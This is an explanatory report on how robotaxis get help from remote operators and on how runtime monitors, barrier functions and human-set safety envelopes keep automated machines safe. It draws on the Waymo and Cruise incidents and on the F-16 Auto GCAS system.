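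Most public information about these arrangements comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who sent questions to seven companies in February 2026. His office reported the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, described the strictest limits on its remote specialists. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that they may only advise, and that the lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The table compares the companies' answers.

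| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest other paths, direct the vehicle to move or stop | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Nevada |
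| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the vehicle, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst | United States |

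Tesla is the exception. According to its letter, an operator may take direct control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less and other measures have failed. This allows a stranded car to be cleared without waiting for someone to reach it. At 10 mph, a car covers 4.5 metres a second, so it travels more than two metres during a half-second delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Delay therefore matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure for its own.

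Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with a fixed steering angle until it reaches the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, thinks the industry makes too much of the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. The distinction does matter for delay, but an assistant's advice can still determine what a car does next.

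### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a removal van blocking a narrow street. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a request for remote assistance then goes through these steps.

1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed. No agent has been watching the car.

2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. Simple requests include checking whether the cabin is clean. A US-based Event Response Team handles collisions and contact with the police.

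3. The car remains under its own control and keeps working on the problem. Most requests end here, because the software finds an answer before the agent does.

4. If it does not, the agent looks at the scene and either answers the question or suggests a path round the van.

5. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect at that moment, and accepts, delays or rejects it. In a Waymo video, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and set off once the way was clear.

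6. The agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo says the average time between request and answer is "a matter of seconds". Markey's office points out that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer than from the US centres, and thinks this undermines Waymo's claim that physical distance matters little. The difference adds only about 0.2 seconds to a full exchange, which matters little for advice because the agent takes longer than that to read and judge the situation. Wherever the agent sits, the scene will have changed by the time an answer arrives. The check in step 5 guards against this.

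The agents do more than help cars through confusing traffic. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

A design is human-in-the-loop, even if the company calls it something else, when the car's software makes it wait for the remote agent's answer. The agent's advice is optional if the car can carry on without it.

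### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined why the agent answered "No".

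Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staffing did not cause this error. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the car had already stopped for the bus and the stop arms were still extended when the car left. It seems more likely that the agent misread the scene. It is impossible to tell from one wrong answer whether fatigue or habitual approval contributed.

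Markey's office observes that the case also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. Sensors can show that a cyclist is in a suggested path, but they help less when the software has asked a person what something means, because the answer is supposed to settle a doubt that the sensors left open. Here the car's initial response was correct, and it went wrong because it accepted the person's correction.

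Waymo says it responds to mistakes by withdrawing the agent's certification at once and requiring retraining. That leaves the question unchanged, so a one-word slip can still release the car. A mistaken "no" may send the car past children who are crossing the road, which is far worse than the minute's delay to an empty car that a mistaken "yes" causes. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "no" to this question, though this would add to the pool's workload.

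Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after earlier incidents in which its vehicles passed school buses. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one on 25 March. The published accounts don't establish whether a remote agent gave wrong advice in those cases.

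### How many vehicles one person can assist

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It said that requests per mile had fallen and that the raw number was not material because its software resolves most requests unaided. May Mobility thought its figures could mislead because companies count differently. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

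Markey wants the figure as a measure of how autonomous the cars really are. It also determines how many people a fleet needs. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, gave a simple formula for the number of robots that one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a vehicle runs for 14.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the operator can serve 29 other vehicles before the first one needs help again. The fan-out, or the number of vehicles one operator can handle, is therefore 30.

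The calculation below uses invented figures for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, with 30 seconds of an operator's time for every request.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per hour, whole fleet | Fan-out | Operators busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 30 | 33 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 15 | 67 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 6 | 167 |

At four requests an hour, about 33 operators are busy on average. A company needs a few more than that because requests arrive irregularly. If the vehicles need help independently of one another, their busy and quiet spells tend to cancel out, and the number of operators needed at any moment varies by only about six either side of the average. With 40 operators, the standard queueing formula predicts that roughly one request in five would be delayed, by an average of 4.5 seconds. With 70, the operators would almost never all be busy at once.

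If something raises the rate to 20 requests an hour for every vehicle, the fleet needs 167 operators. A staff of 70 can answer only 8,400 requests an hour, so the backlog initially grows by 11,600 an hour. Growth then slows because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. The backlog levels off when all the operators are constantly busy and about 580 of the 1,000 vehicles are stopped at any moment, each waiting about four minutes per request.

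Waymo would not give Markey its ratio of operators to vehicles, but it did publish both numbers. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, and about 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles. If the whole fleet were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, the agents could answer at most 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour. Capacity may be lower because not every agent is certified for every type of request. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, the number *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives for the recalls. Keeping February's ratio would take about 105 agents.

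### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software also sent an agent a request to confirm that the car could safely go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment. The check had worked well enough in smaller outages.

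Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. The city gave its version two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The following account combines the two.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
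| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew's route, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall of its cars |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of stuck vehicles reach their peak |

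Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, meaning the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some reports mistakenly described the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that some of the cars stopped because of congestion, not a dark signal.

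Waymo's hotline for first responders became overloaded as well, so the people trying to move the cars had to wait for the company's staff, just as the cars did. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The outage had already raised the number of emergency calls by about 40%.

The requests came together because they had a common cause. On a normal day, a blocked lane in one district does not make a car elsewhere more likely to need help. When the signals failed, hundreds of cars faced the same unfamiliar situation, and each faced it again at the next junction. Stopped cars then made matters worse for the others. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) that the cars travel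 in a line, and if the first one cannot determine what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

Waymo's figures do not fully explain the overload. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had prompted a 30-second request, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which ten operators could handle in six hours. So average demand cannot explain the backlog. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike", so the main reason is probably that many requests arrived at once. Requests may also have taken longer than 30 seconds each, or too few agents may have been certified to answer them. Waymo also does not explain why the surge began five hours after the first signals failed. One guess is that darkness made the junctions harder for the software to interpret, since the sun set shortly before 5 p.m. that day.

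Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a failure of the cars' software. The timeline supports this view. Waymo had detected dark signals almost six hours before it suspended the service, and it let the service run for nearly an hour after the requests surged. A manager who knew the staff's capacity could have started to withdraw cars earlier. Still, the operational failure grew out of a software rule, because Waymo's engineers had decided that a car should wait for confirmation and the company kept that rule as the fleet grew. Waymo says it is refining the confirmation procedure to match its current scale.

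Some of the company's changes were operational. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also reported at a city hearing in March 2026 more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. The main technical change lets staff mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive that information, so they have less need to send a request about each signal.

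### Planning for requests that arrive together

A company could hire enough operators for the worst case, which in the example means 167 for a fleet that normally keeps 33 busy. Sharing one pool of operators among several cities reduces the cost, because staff who usually help cars in Phoenix can help those in San Francisco during a power cut there. Sharing would not help if a faulty software update left cars in every city needing assistance at once.

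Waymo told San Francisco that it can increase the number of agents as demand rises and that it had improved staffing for major incidents. Members of the city's Board of Supervisors were not convinced. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company's representatives could not say how many people it had added for surges. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, called the support system "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Fan-out is also an average, so a ratio that works for months is weak evidence that operators could cope if every car needed help within the same hour.

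Marking a blackout on the map addresses the common cause of the requests. A person decides once that a district has no power and every car there receives that information, so the work no longer grows with the size of the fleet. In the example, the message would have to cut requests by 60%, from 20 an hour to about 8, for 70 operators to cope, and even then they would have almost no slack.

The drawback is that the cars rely more on their own software at junctions where conditions are far from normal. During the San Francisco outage, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of these junctions. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for trouble with manual traffic control. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that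 officers often direct traffic by hand during outages. A car that treats every dark signal in a marked district as a four-way stop may cross more junctions without help, but it could also drive on when an officer has signalled it to wait. The message needs to prevent routine requests for help while still letting a car request help when an officer is directing traffic.

In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. When they come under strain, it can bring in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or limit demand by making fewer robotaxis available. Limiting demand works even when no more staff can be found, although cars already on the road still need somewhere to go.

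Where a car waits for an operator's answer matters as much as how long it waits. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over if they lose their connection. In the power cut, however, the connection still worked but the answer was late, so some cars stayed at the junction. A time limit on waiting would make a car pull over when an answer is late, just as it would if the connection were lost. This would work less well in a crowded city, where several hundred cars may look for space at the kerb at the same moment.

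On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. By the end of the show, according to a letter from the mayor, automated vehicles had also stopped in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses. KQED's report doesn't establish whether a backlog of requests for remote help caused these problems. A crowd, like a power cut, creates the same difficulty for many cars at once, and a company can test for that in advance by simulating requests for help from a whole fleet within the same few minutes.

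## How a machine monitors and corrects itself

A remote operator needs seconds to answer a request, but a car may have less than one second to react when a person steps off the kerb. In such cases, equipment on board has to make the correction. Engineers call the usual arrangement runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the commands of a controller that could not be verified and replaces the unsafe ones while the machine runs.

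Testing alone can't show that a complicated controller is safe enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites the standard in commercial aviation, where designers must address any dangerous failure likely to occur more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log a billion hours, and a software update would restart the count. With runtime assurance, engineers put most of their effort into verifying the monitor and the backup, which are simpler, and they don't have to repeat that work when the main controller changes.

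### A simple controller behind a complicated one

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the classic design, Simplex, in the 1990s. Sha later explained it with a program that sorts a list. The program has a fast sorting method that may contain errors and a slow one known to be correct. It runs the fast method, checks the result, and uses the slow method if the check fails, so it is always correct and usually fast. Sha's other example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older and better-understood 747.

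A robot can't undo a collision the way a program can re-sort a list after a mistake, so its monitor has to predict collisions before they happen. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. Its monitor runs ten times a second.

1. The robot is 1.3 m from the wall, and the primary controller proposes to hold the speed.

2. The monitor predicts the result. By the next check, the robot would be 1.1 m from the wall, still at 2 m/s.

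3. The monitor simulates the backup, which is full braking, from that predicted position. The robot would stop 0.1 m short of the wall.

4. Because the backup would still work, the decision logic passes the command through unchanged.

5. A tenth of a second later, the primary controller proposes the same thing again. This time the robot would end up 0.9 m from the wall, too close to stop. The decision logic rejects the command, the backup brakes immediately, and the robot stops 0.1 m from the wall.

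The monitor accepts a command from the primary controller only if a backup controller could still keep the system safe afterward, so the backup remains available at the next step. The primary controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. It can also be software that is still learning by trial and error, in which case researchers call the monitor a shield.

The safe set is the set of states from which the backup still works. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

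For the robot, one formula describes the safe set. For an aircraft or a robot arm with many joints, engineers often can't find such a formula, so the monitor simulates the backup during operation, as in step 3. The simulated path has to end somewhere the machine can stay indefinitely. A ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A longer simulation makes more states usable but accumulates more error.

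Simulation also allows the backup itself to be unverified. The monitor checks each escape path the backup generates, and if the backup can't find a new one, the machine follows the last path that passed.

Near the boundary of the safe set, the machine may switch rapidly between its two controllers, which wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. Designers can reduce this with a latch, which keeps the backup controller in control until some release condition is met. In some systems, that condition is a reset by a person.

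### Correcting only as much as necessary

A control barrier function avoids the abrupt switch. It is a number, h, that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the robot, a natural choice is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance, v the speed towards the wall and a the strongest braking available. If u is the acceleration towards the wall that the controller commands, d shrinks at the rate v and the stopping distance grows at the rate vu/a. Therefore

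dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a).

The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. When the condition holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which never falls below zero, so the robot never leaves the safe set. Substituting the expression for dh/dt gives a limit on the command:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At every check, the filter finds the command within this limit that is closest to the one the primary controller requests. For a robot with a single motor command, it takes the smaller of the requested command and the limit. A permitted command always exists inside the safe set, because full braking (u = −a) keeps h constant.

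The table below shows the limit for a robot that reaches each distance at 2 m/s, with a = 2 m/s² and γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Barrier h | Highest permitted acceleration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² | Any command may pass |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | The robot may hold its speed but not gain any |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² | At least half braking |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | At least three-quarters braking |
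| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | Full braking |

The Simplex monitor did nothing until the robot was 1.1 m from the wall and then applied full braking. The filter starts braking at 3 m, gently at first. With γ = 4, it would not brake until 1.5 m, so the intervention would feel more abrupt. In simulations of both methods, Hobbs and colleagues found the filters slightly more conservative than the switches.

This kind of filter suits the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders submit code over the internet to drive a group of small robots. The staff can't verify every submission, so a barrier-function filter prevents collisions while keeping the robots' movements as close as possible to what each experimenter specified.

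A barrier function with a known formula does not need a backup controller. Finding the formula is easy for a robot avoiding a wall but very hard for many real machines. Hobbs and colleagues still advise keeping a backup in case the real machine behaves differently from its model and the filter can find no permitted command.

### Revising the limits during operation

Both methods take the braking strength, a, as given, so somebody or something has to revise it if the brakes wear. A common template for this is MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. The IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described it in 2003 as a way for large computer systems to manage themselves, and engineers later applied it to robots and vehicles.

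Suppose the robot's brakes have worn.

- **Monitor:** The software records the commanded and the actual deceleration each time the robot brakes.
- **Analyse:** It finds that full braking now yields only 1.2 m/s², so the robot needs 1.67 m to stop from 2 m/s.
- **Plan:** It works out that a lower top speed of 1.55 m/s would restore the old stopping distance of 1 m, and it schedules a repair.
- **Execute:** It gives the controller the new speed limit and the safety filter the new value of a.

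The shared knowledge includes the model of the robot, its limits, its goals and the record of past braking. All four stages use it, so one wrong entry can cause errors in every stage. If a faulty speed sensor made the brakes seem stronger than they are, this loop would loosen the safety filter. A cautious designer might therefore let the software tighten limits by itself but require a technician's approval to relax them.

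MAPE-K describes how to organise adaptation but does not guarantee that the adapted machine is safe. It also works more slowly than runtime assurance. A MAPE-K loop can need several stops to detect worn brakes, while the safety filter has to act within a tenth of a second. The two work well together if the MAPE-K loop keeps the safety filter's model up to date.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

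Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the primary controller. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it over nearly three decades. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* calls such crashes the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. They can happen when a pilot faints, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target.

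The system combines precise navigation data, including GPS, with a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began. When that path, with a safety buffer, touches the mapped terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, wings level, and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 always uses this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots recognise from their training.

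A recovery that began too early would interrupt pilots who meant to fly low. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, where zero seconds means that the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

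The developers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. This order, which puts the system's purpose last, proved critical to its acceptance. The recovery does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

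In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona fainted during a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. His F-16 went into a dive and dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. A cockpit voice also warned the student about his altitude, but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

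He might have woken in time without the system, but similar cases make that seem unlikely. Two F-16 pilots who fainted over Nevada in 2020 also woke during the automatic pull-up. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that their own actions would have come too late (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*).

The latest count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The head of its Israeli branch said in December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

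The Safety Center also credits the system with saving three F-22s (The Aviationist, *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots*, 2022). Adding these to the manufacturer's figures gives 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. But Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three as a definite save (Popular Science, *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*). In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself (EurAsian Times, *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*).

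The count of 12 F-16s has not changed since April 2022. Either the system has not had to save an F-16 in more than four years, or Lockheed Martin is repeating an old figure. The counts leave out needless recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they do not give its success rate.

Users of Auto GCAS seem convinced that it works. The contract to equip Israel's F-16s with it is worth tens of millions of dollars, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports plans to install it on two types of Navy aircraft.

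### What a machine-checked proof covers

Runtime assurance moves trust from the primary controller to the monitor, so designers need strong evidence that the monitor works correctly. If they added a second monitor to watch the first, they would need the same evidence for the second. One alternative is to prove mathematically that the monitor's logic is correct and have a computer check each step of the proof.

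*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people. It is written in Lean 4, a language in which programmers can both run code and prove properties of it. The monitor receives the distance between robot and person, the robot's speed, the force of any contact, whether a person is present and whether someone has pressed an emergency stop. It compares the measurements with preset thresholds and classifies the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency. The corresponding actions are to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

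| Proved for every choice of thresholds and every set of readings | Taken as given |
|---|---|
| The monitor selects only actions that the policy allows for the computed risk | The policy suits the workplace |
| The robot continues without restriction only if the computed risk is "safe" | The readings are true and the thresholds are sensible |
| No milder action would comply with the policy | The ranking of actions from mild to severe is right |
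| The same readings always produce the same action | The robot receives the action and carries it out in time |

Rashid also ran the monitor on seven invented situations and proved that it gives the intended response in each. For example, excessive contact force leads to a protective stop even when the measured distance looks safe. He has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

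The theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, including unsafe ones. If an installer set the monitor to stop the robot one centimetre from a person, the proofs would still hold, but the robot would hit people. The monitor also checks each set of readings separately and does not calculate a stopping distance. To show that people are safe, an engineer would also have to prove that the robot can stop within the chosen distance from any speed it may reach, and that the sensors are accurate enough.

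Hobbs and colleagues describe assume-guarantee reasoning, a method for joining such proofs. Engineers prove that a component's output has certain properties as long as its input meets stated assumptions, then show that another component guarantees those assumptions. LeanSafeHRC could supply one of these proofs. However, the combined proof still depends on sensor measurements of the physical world, which engineers have to support with testing.

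### Wrong models, failed sensors and false alarms

Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², but its monitor is still set for 2 m/s². The Simplex monitor starts to brake 1.1 m from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The barrier-function filter would keep the robot off the wall because it starts to slow the robot from 3 m away, but only by luck, since its safety proof relies on the stronger brakes.

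A sounder approach is to enforce the limit for the worst conditions the designer considers possible. Suppose braking may be as weak as 1 m/s², the distance reading may be 0.2 m too long, and the brakes may take 0.1 seconds to respond. At 2 m/s, the robot then needs 2 m to stop, plus 0.2 m for the sensor error and 0.2 m for the delay, so the monitor has to keep it 2.4 m from the wall instead of 1 m. On a dry floor with a good sensor, most of that extra distance is unnecessary, and it may keep the robot out of places where it needs to work.

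A failed sensor can make a backup system dangerous. If the F-16's navigation system gave the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and doesn't activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Boeing's MCAS had no such protection and acted on readings from a single faulty sensor in two fatal 737 MAX crashes. Common checks look for missing signals and values outside a reasonable range, so they miss wrong values within that range. Disabling a faulty system also leaves the pilot unprotected, so the pilot has to be told that it is off.

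False alarms are a problem partly because monitors check so often. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the machine will intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of operation. How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on the machine. Passengers put up with lift doors that reopen for no reason, but one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Uber's engineers also feared needless braking when they added the one-second pause to the test car in Tempe.

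Monitors can also conflict. An aircraft flying low may have to dive to avoid another aircraft and climb to avoid the ground. Engineers can build a combined system that considers both hazards and rules out manoeuvres that avoid one by causing the other, but this costs more and takes longer. Or they can keep the monitors separate and deal with the most urgent hazard first. This is easier to verify but may break a less urgent limit, for example if an aircraft enters forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground.

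Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the whole job or when failure would not be serious. A monitor adds cost, more parts that can fail, and another target for hackers.

### The Cruise collision

When an automated car can't continue its trip, its backup is supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state and often a stop. The car may stop in its lane, where other traffic could hit it, or pull over to the kerb, which requires it to keep moving. The safer option depends on the situation, which the software has to assess correctly before it chooses.

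On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

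Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent reconstructed the collision for an investigation that Cruise commissioned. They found that the software had misjudged where the woman was when the car hit her, so it classified the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over makes sense because it clears the lane. A camera on the left of the car showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not identify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

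In runtime assurance terms, the car had already stopped in a state where it could stay, and its fallback took it out of that state. Every metre of movement did more harm here, although a stationary car is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing. The pull-over was safe only if nobody was under or just in front of the car, and the software never confirmed that. The car had recently detected a pedestrian ahead and then hit something, so the software could have treated the pedestrian's disappearance from view as a reason to stay put.

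A more accurate classifier would reduce such errors. To limit the harm when the classifier is wrong, the car could also stay still after a collision until it had positive evidence that the space around and beneath it was clear. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. By then, California had suspended the company's permits for driverless operation.

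### What people still decide

People can't take part in decisions that a monitor makes ten times a second, but they can decide what it enforces. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) proposes that people set the limits within which a machine may act, working at human speed, while the machine enforces those limits at its own speed. He argues that organisations use machine learning largely because it is fast, so making it wait for human approval defeats the purpose.

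In Manheim's dynamic envelope, software watches for changes in the situation and refers them to people, who adjust the limits on the machine if necessary. These people could work for a regulator or an industry body rather than the machine's operator. Manheim places this method between two existing ones, the provable envelope and the circuit breaker. A provable envelope follows from a complete model of the situation, as when every car keeps enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as physically possible. It gives the strongest guarantee, but only where such a model exists. A circuit breaker, like the rule that halts trading when share prices move too far, needs no model but offers much weaker protection.

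For the robot on the wet floor, a supervisor could lower the assumed braking strength from 2 to 1 m/s² at the start of a rainy day, and the monitor would apply that value to every command until someone changed it. The supervisor could take several minutes to decide without slowing the robot's reactions.

Manheim knew of no system of this kind in 2018. Some current systems have parts of one. An F-16 pilot who selects a smaller buffer before flying low sets an envelope that Auto GCAS then enforces. Waymo's staff do something similar when they mark a district as blacked out, which changes how every car there treats dark traffic lights.

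The weak point is the delay between a change in the world and a change in the limits. If someone spills oil on the floor, the robot keeps using the old braking strength until the software or the supervisor detects the spill. Limits strict enough to allow for such surprises slow the robot and cost money every day, so people will be tempted to loosen them. Manheim acknowledges that the people who set the limits will disagree about how cautious to be.

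People also decide in advance when a machine has to wait for them. The Cruise car needed to brake faster than any remote operator could have told it to, but once it had stopped, it could have waited for one. A rule could require any car that hits a person to stay still until someone has looked through its cameras. In this case, that would have blocked traffic for a few minutes.

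## How the surroundings inform and limit a machine

A runtime monitor enforces limits, but the right limits often depend on things outside the machine. The robot that could stop in 1 m on a dry floor needed 2 m on a wet one, although nothing in its motors or software had changed.

The surroundings can affect a machine's behaviour in three ways. The machine may respond to conditions it senses itself, as when a car measures fog and slows down. Infrastructure may grant or withhold permission, as when a train waits for a control centre to clear the line. Other people may react to the machine's actions and so change what it faces next, as when a car edges into a queue and another driver drops back to let it in.

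These arrangements fail in different ways. A car whose camera has fogged up may continue as if the road were clear, whereas a train that receives no permission stops. If the other driver does not drop back, there can be a crash even if every part of the automated car works correctly.

### The conditions a machine can handle

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which engineers designed an automated system. A robotaxi's domain might cover the streets of one mapped city at up to 70 km/h, in rain but not snow, with at least 20 m of visibility. The car may drive well in light snow, but nobody has shown that it does.

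The car can easily check some limits by comparing its position with a map, and its speed and the time of day with fixed values. Weather takes more inference. Fog scatters the pulses of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and wheels that slip under braking suggest ice. A disagreement between two sensors, or between the road and the map, may also mean that the car has left its domain. The hardest limits to check are those that no sensor measures directly, such as "no closed lanes". The software has to infer whether a lane is closed from cones, signs and the behaviour of other traffic.

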